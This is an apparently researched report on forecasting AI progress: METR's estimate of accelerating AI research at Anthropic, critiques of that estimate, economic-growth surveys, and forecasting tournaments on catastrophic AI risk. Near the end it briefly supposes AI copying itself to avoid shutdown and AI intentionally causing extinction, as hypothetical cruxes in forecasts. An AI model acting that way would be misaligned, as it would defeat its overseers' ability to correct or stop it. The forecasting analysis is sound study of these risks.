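The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

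The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

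The estimate depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the unreleased models also matter, because someone who looked only at public ones could see a single jump, when Anthropic released Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

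METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. These findings surprised some close observers. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

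OpenAI's figures show heavy use of AI but are harder to translate into a rate of progress. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may not account for all of the increase. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI expected the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law implies.

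Results from November are similarly uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They were good at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). Because the 46% figure averages such different tasks, it is of little use in predicting whether the failures will delay the rest of the research.

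### How much faster the researchers would have to work

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Progress in AI comes from both training compute and better software. If software had supplied half of the earlier progress and training compute stayed on trend, software would have to advance three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software had supplied two thirds, it would have to advance two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and about AI's share of it.

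Software research in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model she uses, the two matter equally:

software progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays on trend, labour must speed up by the square of the speedup in software progress, so making that progress two to three times as fast requires labour to be four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so AI has to help more and more to sustain the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests that researchers may now need to work about 10 times as fast as they would without AI. By this she means that each researcher would do ten days' work in one day, which is far more useful than hiring ten times as many people.

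Informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat gave a similar figure. Staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their own work, and by October they were reporting a 12-fold speedup. By Amdahl's law, a 12-fold speedup on their old work means they saved at least eleven twelfths of the time it used to take, or about 92%.

### The case against the large estimates

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings when they appeared but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not experimental compute. In Greenblatt's model of AI progress, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gave researchers no more help than before. Tadepalli thinks some increase above trend is extremely likely, because a company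 whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. He expects that experimental compute mattered about as much as AI's help.

Under Cotra's formula, making software progress three times as fast requires labour to speed up ninefold if experimental compute stays on trend, but only threefold if experimental compute is also three times its trend level. The cause of a speedup also matters for the future, because a company can't keep buying chips faster than planned unless it has the money and someone can make them. OpenAI's growing supply of chips makes the objection more plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much Anthropic's experimental compute grew.

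Tadepalli also distrusts the self-reports. He tests them with a more modest figure of 7, which in Greenblatt's model would be enough for AI to speed up overall progress by about 1.6 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains how to interpret such numbers. A fourfold "serial labor acceleration" means that AI is as useful to the company as having all its technical staff work four times as fast, including in their meetings and thinking. In April, Greenblatt, the post's author, considered even a fourfold acceleration very unlikely.

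Tadepalli calculates that if the true speed-up were sevenfold, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. He assumes that each additional researcher working in parallel contributes less, much as 100 times as many coders provide only about 10 times as much labour in the AI Futures Project's model. By that rule, a company would need 49 times as many researchers to match a sevenfold speed-up, so it would do as well with its best AI and one in 49 of its researchers as with all of them and without that AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to the trade.

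OpenAI asked its own researchers a version of this question and published the survey in a second post, *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026). Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, losing 40% of the staff is equivalent to losing a speed-up of about 1.3 times (the square root of 1/0.6). In Greenblatt's model, a speed-up of that size would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

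The survey is a better guide than the emoji polls because it asks people to give something up, but a speed-up of 1.3 is probably too low. GPT-5.2 dates from late 2025 and was already useful for coding, so the answers leave out whatever help it gave. METR's comparison goes back to models from before October 2025, which were weaker still. The survey also covers a different company. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be higher than 1.3, but not by much.

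Code output can be measured without relying on anyone's impression of their own speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, put this figure into several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, provided each line of code was as good and as concise as before. That would count against the lowest estimates, but it wouldn't support the estimates of seven or twelve. However, Anthropic says the eightfold figure "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, which casts doubt on the assumption that Kwa's result depends on.

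Better measurements are hard to get. METR (2026), in a survey of technical workers published in May, distinguishes doing a task faster from producing more value. A researcher might use AI to build a minor dashboard in minutes instead of days, and truthfully report a huge gain in speed but a small gain in value. Experiments can instead understate the benefit of AI. METR (2026) described in February how developers in one trial avoided submitting tasks that AI could do much faster, because they might be told to do them without it. One avoided work that would take 20 hours alone and 2 with AI. The trial would then miss the tasks on which AI helps most.

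Critics of Tadepalli's first two objections can also point out that the pace of progress matters whatever caused it. One forecast by Lifland and colleagues extends the recent rate of progress, with no further boost from automation, and still reaches a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. But if that rate depends on an unusual burst of spending on chips, extending it for another year assumes the burst will continue.

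### Whether skill at AI research carries over to other work

Tadepalli's remaining objection is that METR's findings, even if correct, provide little evidence about the AI Futures Project's further forecast of TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts in almost every field. METR studied how fast AI is improving AI research, mostly through tasks with clear answers.

At the workshop, some participants thought it obvious that an AI able to automate AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others thought it would need costly new data for each field. Toner and colleagues trace the dispute to two technical questions. The first is sample efficiency, or how well an AI learns a new task from limited data. The second is serial experimentation, or the need to see the result of one experiment before designing the next, which limits progress wherever trials are slow and simulations are poor. An AI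 company has plenty of data about its own work and can run many experiments on its own chips, so AI research might be one of the easiest fields to automate. But that research could also make AI learn more efficiently, as the AI Futures Project argues about driving. Measuring how much faster AI research is going can't settle the dispute.

A small study from 2025 suggests that this second dispute may outlast the first. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The experts' median chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%, the figures that Bengio and colleagues cite. The participants also said how various discoveries would change their forecasts. If AI began to outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18% and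 the experts' to 20.5%, so the two groups would almost agree. They would learn little from AI outperforming people on RE-Bench, whose research tasks take about a day, since many already expected it by 2027.

The experts and superforecasters also estimated the chance of extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Many experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects. Eighteen people are too few for precise numbers, and some of their answers differed by factors of thousands. Even so, the results are a reason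 to treat acceleration and its consequences as separate questions.

### Why both sides can explain away new data

The larger expert panel has already underestimated AI's progress at programming once. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth wave of the LEAP survey, run in November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five of them, two of which no earlier model had solved. The experts were clearly too cautious, but people could disagree about how large an advance the result shows.

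Toner and colleagues expect this to keep happening, because each side has a ready explanation for results that seem to go against it. Suppose AI performs badly at operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress may see a limit in its general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress may reasonably blame the software connecting the AI to the screen, and predict sudden improvement once engineers fix it. Or suppose AI takes over a growing share of research tasks. One side may see the start of compounding progress, while the other may reasonably reply that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check, so automating them faster only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

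Forecasters can also agree for opposite reasons. In LEAP's fourth wave, some panellists explained high company valuations and heavy spending on data centres as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies earn much more without hiring. The median expert expected people with up to a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies through 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some attributed the drop to AI and others to the wider economy, so if the forecast comes true, it will be little evidence of how much research AI has automated.

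The workshop participants still thought better measurements were worth having. Toner and colleagues group their proposals by where the information would come from:

- Tests of broad abilities, such as finishing long tasks, handling messy tasks with unclear goals, and learning new skills on the fly.
- Benchmarks for AI research, arranged as a ladder from engineering through running experiments and proposing ideas to strategy and leadership. They knew of none for the top two rungs.
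- Signs inside companies, such as the size of the tasks that researchers delegate, how spending is divided between staff and computing power, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones.

Most of these would be more informative in combination. If progress kept accelerating while experimental compute stayed on trend, and agents were choosing research directions as well as carrying them out, that would be strong evidence for compounding productivity. If companies used ever more agents but progress fell back towards its historical rate, that would be evidence against an explosion. In that case, how researchers spent their time would help to distinguish the other models. Under Amdahl's law, they would spend more and more of it on the same few tasks, whereas in an expanding pie they would keep moving to new ones. If compounding had fizzled, they might have little left to do even though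 progress had slowed.

If progress stayed at twice the old rate, that would be harder to interpret. By Cotra's argument, AI's help would have to keep growing to sustain that pace, because ideas would be running out faster. A sceptic could equally read it as a one-time speedup that didn't compound.

### What only the companies can see

Companies hold much of the information that would distinguish between these possibilities, and they publish it selectively. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, and Cotra notes that it includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. An outside critic would most want to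 check METR's reasoning on these two points. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's estimate therefore deserves more weight than a company's own announcement, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

Privacy also affects how much warning the public gets. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated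 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. The workshop participants generally favoured more transparency but disagreed about how much should be compulsory. Some who had worked in government said companies were already willing to share information with agencies informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict disclosure rules could give company lawyers more say over what is shared, and so cut off some of the information officials now get.

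## Whether capable AI quickly transforms the economy

The second critical uncertainty is how quickly the rest of the economy will change once AI is highly capable. This uncertainty would remain even if AI companies published everything about their research. It matters for planning in its own right because a government that expects millions of people to leave work needs different policies from one that expects slightly faster growth.

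### Forecasts with and without an assumption about AI

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and about 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it.

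Participants forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first without any assumption about AI, then assuming that AI progress through the end of 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid, in scenarios much like LEAP's. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. But AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as people are today, so participants could not justify a modest forecast for the rapid scenario by arguing that AI would still make too many mistakes.

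The table gives the groups' median forecasts for about 2050 and the average chance they gave to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. It combines the industry and policy groups as "AI experts". Growth means annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth, no assumption | Growth, rapid progress | Participation, no assumption | Participation, rapid progress |
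|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The groups agreed even more closely about the near future. Their median forecasts for economic growth up to 2030 were all 2.4% or 2.5% a year, close to the recent rate of 2.4% and slightly above most official and private forecasts, which are around 2%. Every group expected AI to improve a great deal while the economy grew at about the same rate as before.

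Under rapid progress, the experts as a whole forecast growth of around 4% by 2050. The economists forecast 3.5%, which would double the size of the economy in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. They also expected labor force participation to fall to 55%, from 62% in early 2026. Karger and colleagues compared this with the economists' forecast for slow progress and attributed roughly 10 million of the lost jobs to AI. Yet the economists expected unemployment of only 6%. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so a government that watched only the unemployment rate could miss most of the change.

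These would be large shifts, but the United States has seen growth, participation and inequality at similar levels before. No group's median forecast was close to the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed. The typical economist was still very unsure, giving an 80% chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1% and 7% under rapid progress.

### Why the dispute would outlast an answer about AI

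In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) compared published forecasts and concluded that economists disagree about the future economy because they disagree about future AI, writing that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues quote this line and reach the opposite conclusion.

They apply the law of total variance twice, first across scenarios and then across forecasters. For growth in 2030, 16.1% of the variance in economists' forecasts arises because they expect different growth in the same scenario, and only 0.3% because they assign different probabilities to the scenarios. Almost all the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. For participation in 2050, different expectations within the same scenario account for 39.7% of the variance, and different scenario probabilities for 0.2%.

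The second source is so small partly because economists expect rapid progress to raise growth only modestly. The published variances imply that average expected growth in 2030 is about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than otherwise. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Raising that chance from 6.7% to 20% would increase expected growth by only about 0.13 points. But even when all of them assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%.

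If the economists had expected rapid progress to add 15 points to growth, the same difference in probability would have changed expected growth by 2 points, and disagreement about AI would have mattered much more. So Cunningham's conclusion could be right for a group that includes people who expect explosive growth, while Karger and colleagues are right about their economists. Karger's team also capped growth at 10% when pooling the forecasts, which limited the influence of experts who had forecast much higher growth.

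The variance result has other weaknesses. Two economists who agree completely about AI may expect different growth because they disagree about immigration or trade wars, and the method counts this as disagreement within a scenario. The scenarios also stop in 2030, so forecasts for 2050 may differ because people imagine different AI after 2030. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have pictured different abilities under the same label. They think this mattered little, because those who departed from the rapid scenario mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

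A comparison with LEAP supports their conclusion without using the variance method. In February 2026, LEAP's respondents gave rapid progress a higher probability than participants in this survey had, but their economic forecasts were similar. Economists would also be less sure about growth if they learned that AI progress would be rapid. The standard deviation of their pooled forecasts for 2030 is 1.5 points with no assumption about AI progress and 2.0 points under rapid progress. A planner who waits for the argument about AI's abilities to end may then face a wider range of economic outcomes than before.

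Some policies can go ahead anyway. More than two thirds of each group supported retraining workers displaced by automation. But the typical economist expected retraining to raise labour force participation by only about one percentage point by 2030 if AI progressed rapidly, and several doubted that the programmes could keep up. The groups disagreed about larger measures. For instance, a guaranteed government job had the support of 57% of the public and 14% of economists.

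### Bottlenecks and automated research

Published estimates differ far more than the survey's medians. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts the work of two economists. Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, reasoning that most of the tasks now exposed to AI are of low value, hard to automate reliably, or both. In Anton Korinek's scenarios, GDP grows by up to 18% a year, though the highest figure assumes AGI.

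Growth can stay modest even with very capable AI if some essential work still needs people. Let X be the amount of work that machines do, relative to today, and hold human work constant at 1. In a standard model that gives the two kinds of work equal weight, output relative to today is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily machine work can replace human work. If replacement is difficult (ρ = −1), ten times as much machine work raises output only 1.8-fold, and output can never more than double, however much machine work is added. This limit is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy. If replacement is easy (ρ = ½), ten times as much machine work raises output 4.3-fold, and adding more can raise output without limit.

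Several economists have built models in which replacement is difficult. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate both production and research, but growth still slows because human labour improves slowly.

The economists in the survey most often argued instead that firms take decades to reorganize around a new technology. They also pointed out that power stations and data centres take years to build, and that an ageing population and lower immigration could offset some of the gains.

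The case for explosive growth depends on AI doing research as well as production. When researchers are human, their number depends on the population, so a richer economy does not automatically gain many more of them. If AI can do the research, the economy can add researchers by buying chips. These AI researchers find better ways to produce things, and the extra output pays for more chips. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models in which this loop keeps raising the growth rate. After reviewing the arguments, Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

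As in the AI Futures Project's model, the gains must outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) expresses this condition as a number, r, which must be above 1 once AI has fully automated AI research. It cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of that research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But experiments are often much slower elsewhere in the economy, so these estimates are weak evidence about research there.

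Both sides accept that bottlenecks exist. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that in earlier growth theory, explosive growth required full automation, because essential tasks that lag behind eventually limit overall growth. Davidson and co-authors, whose model is also described in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The dispute therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks, including physical ones, and whether people will keep some of them permanently.

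### GDP and jobs in late 2026

So far, AI has affected American GDP mainly through spending on data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how the economy would have performed without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. He assumes that 75% of the extra investment went on imports, which do not add to American GDP. He estimates that this spending raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% when the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices is included.

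These are increases in the size of the economy, not in its annual growth rate. They are also a poor measure of how useful AI is, because building a data centre creates work for builders even if nobody benefits from the AI inside it. Furman left productivity gains out of the calculation, and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the more optimistic view that AI was starting to raise productivity, after productivity growth doubled in 2025. But CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* shows that the growth figure depends heavily on the measure. Output per hour grew by roughly 2.5% over the year to early 2026, while total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and equipment cannot explain, grew by only 0.07% after an adjustment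 for how intensively firms used their existing staff and machines.

Federal Reserve economists also doubt that AI caused the recent improvement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think it probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, and they find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They finished most of their analysis in June, so their work is good evidence against a large effect by early 2026 but cannot rule out one that began later in the year.

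The job figures show a clearer change, but its cause is unclear. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The report found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from growth between 2005 and 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report's researchers say companies mostly stopped hiring rather than laying people off.

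The size of the gap depends heavily on which past trend an analyst extends. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon extended the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 and found a shortfall twice as large, though his figures suggest that he also counted a somewhat wider group of jobs. He is the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, so even closely connected analysts can get very different totals.

AI may explain only part of either figure. Companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that white-collar industries began cutting jobs long before AI threatened wider losses, while their output kept growing. Entry-level vacancies are a more specific sign of AI's effect. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in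 industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed across the broader economy.

Studies also differ on whether AI is causing employment to fall among young workers. Karger and colleagues cite American research that found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found similar falls, but they were not linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI. If AI were replacing these workers directly, the falls should be larger at firms that use it.

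The wider labour market has hidden much of the change. White-collar industries account for about 22% of American jobs, and overall unemployment was 4.3% in June, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). Economists in the survey had expected white-collar work to rise slightly as a share of the labour force by 2030. The recent decline runs counter to that forecast, although the survey and the job reports may define white-collar work differently.

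### What would separate the views

These figures don't yet show which growth model is right. Forecasters who expect explosive growth and those who expect modest growth can agree that AI has not yet automated enough work for the loop to start, but disagree about whether it ever will automate that much.

The share of income that goes to workers would be more informative. In the example above, if each kind of work earns what it adds to output, people start with half of all income. After machine work grows tenfold, their share rises to 91% if machines can't easily replace people, but falls to 24% if they can. The share rises in the first case because human work has become scarce relative to machine work. A falling share could also mean that AI was still taking over new tasks, but either explanation would count against a fixed bottleneck.

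If AI progresses rapidly, economists in the survey expected workers' share of income to fall from about 55% in 2025 to 45% in 2050, and AI experts expected it to fall to 40%. These forecasts don't fit a simple model in which a fixed set of human tasks limits AI's effect. The economists' modest growth forecasts make more sense if they expect AI to replace people gradually, with slow adoption and other pressures limiting the gains.

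Total factor productivity is an earlier test. Economists expected it to grow by 1.2% a year up to 2030 without assuming anything about AI, and by about 2% in a scenario of rapid AI progress. If AI reached the abilities in that scenario but productivity growth stayed near 1% for years afterwards, that would support those who expect slow adoption. Growth far above 2% would show that the economists had underestimated AI's effect, even if they had judged its abilities correctly.

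To test AI's effect on jobs, researchers could repeat the Danish comparison with American employers and check whether firms that adopt AI cut junior hiring more than similar firms that do not. If white-collar hiring recovered when interest rates fell, AI would look like a smaller cause of the decline. The argument for explosive growth also needs evidence from research outside computing, such as AI shortening the time from a drug's design to its approval, including the trials.

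## Whether advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe

Two people could agree about how fast AI research will go and how the economy will respond, and still differ more than a hundredfold over the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. This is the third critical uncertainty for a planner, because the size of that risk determines how much cost and delay a government should accept for safety. It may be the hardest of the three to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought the two sides together to debate it, and both times hardly anyone changed their mind.

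### The 2022 tournament

The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats to humanity. They made forecasts, refined them in teams over four stages, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so on long-range questions the institute also asked participants to predict one another's answers, and rewarded those who came closest.

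The researcher Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

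The groups' estimates of the probability by 2100 differed about sixfold for the first event and eightfold for the second. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the difference may come from how fragile they think the world is in general.

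Both groups' estimates are open to doubt. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the tournament's experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement long concerned about AI risk. The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk, but this is weak evidence for the superforecasters' view, because superforecasters did better mainly at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. Both groups also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

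Very small probabilities are hard to elicit from anyone. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. One of the institute's staff expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested this.

A survey after the tournament suggested that timing accounted for part of the gap. Among those who answered it, superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% and experts at 2%, a ninefold difference. When they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, they gave 1% and 6%. When the deadline was also extended to 2200, they gave 3% and 7%, little more than a twofold difference.

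The groups agreed more about where to direct resources. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, perhaps because they thought AI risk was more neglected.

### Eight weeks of argument

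Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. They chose sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1%, and concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Because they selected people with opposing views, the gap between the groups can't be used to estimate how far experts in general disagree.

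An existential catastrophe here meant human extinction or an extreme collapse. A collapse counted only if the population stayed below one million, or the world's annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. An AI that seized power but left a large population alive would not count.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online, questioned outside specialists, and paired off every two weeks for video calls in which each had to summarize the other's views. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%.

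The debate caused little of even this small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Forecasts also varied widely around the median in each group. The concerned participants' final forecasts ranged from 2.4% to 55%, and the most worried sceptic finished at 2%, closer to the lowest of these than to the forecasts of most other sceptics.

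Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle, since each group could summarize most of the other's case. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned participants' arguments left out an important one, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The concerned participants had put this claim first in their own list.

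Adversarial collaborations often don't change people's views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, but the AI forecasters had only arguments and existing evidence to work with.

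### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer on other questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years. Severe harm meant extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. But they expected it at very different times:

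| When AI first does severe harm | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. The forecasters agree here on a central estimate, but the period is too long for anyone to forecast with much skill, and most decisions about AI concern the first row.

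The groups also gave very different dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never". To explain why this might take 350 years longer than building powerful AI, some sceptics said that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, or that AI would be slow to gain the physical abilities needed to control resources. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. Much of this resembles Kapoor and Narayanan's case for slow diffusion.

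The two groups disagreed most about AI acting on its own goals. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the figures were 0.5% and 0.03%. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that misuse would cause a large fall in well-being. A planner could therefore win wider support for measures against misuse than for measures that assume an AI will try to harm people.

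### How much one answer is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. A crux is a question whose answer would change people's minds about the larger dispute. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best into forecasting questions and ranked them by value of information, which is how much someone expects a question's answer to change their belief.

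Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will fall to 15.7%. These numbers are consistent with her current forecast, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. Finding out which happens will change her forecast by an average of 5.6 percentage points.

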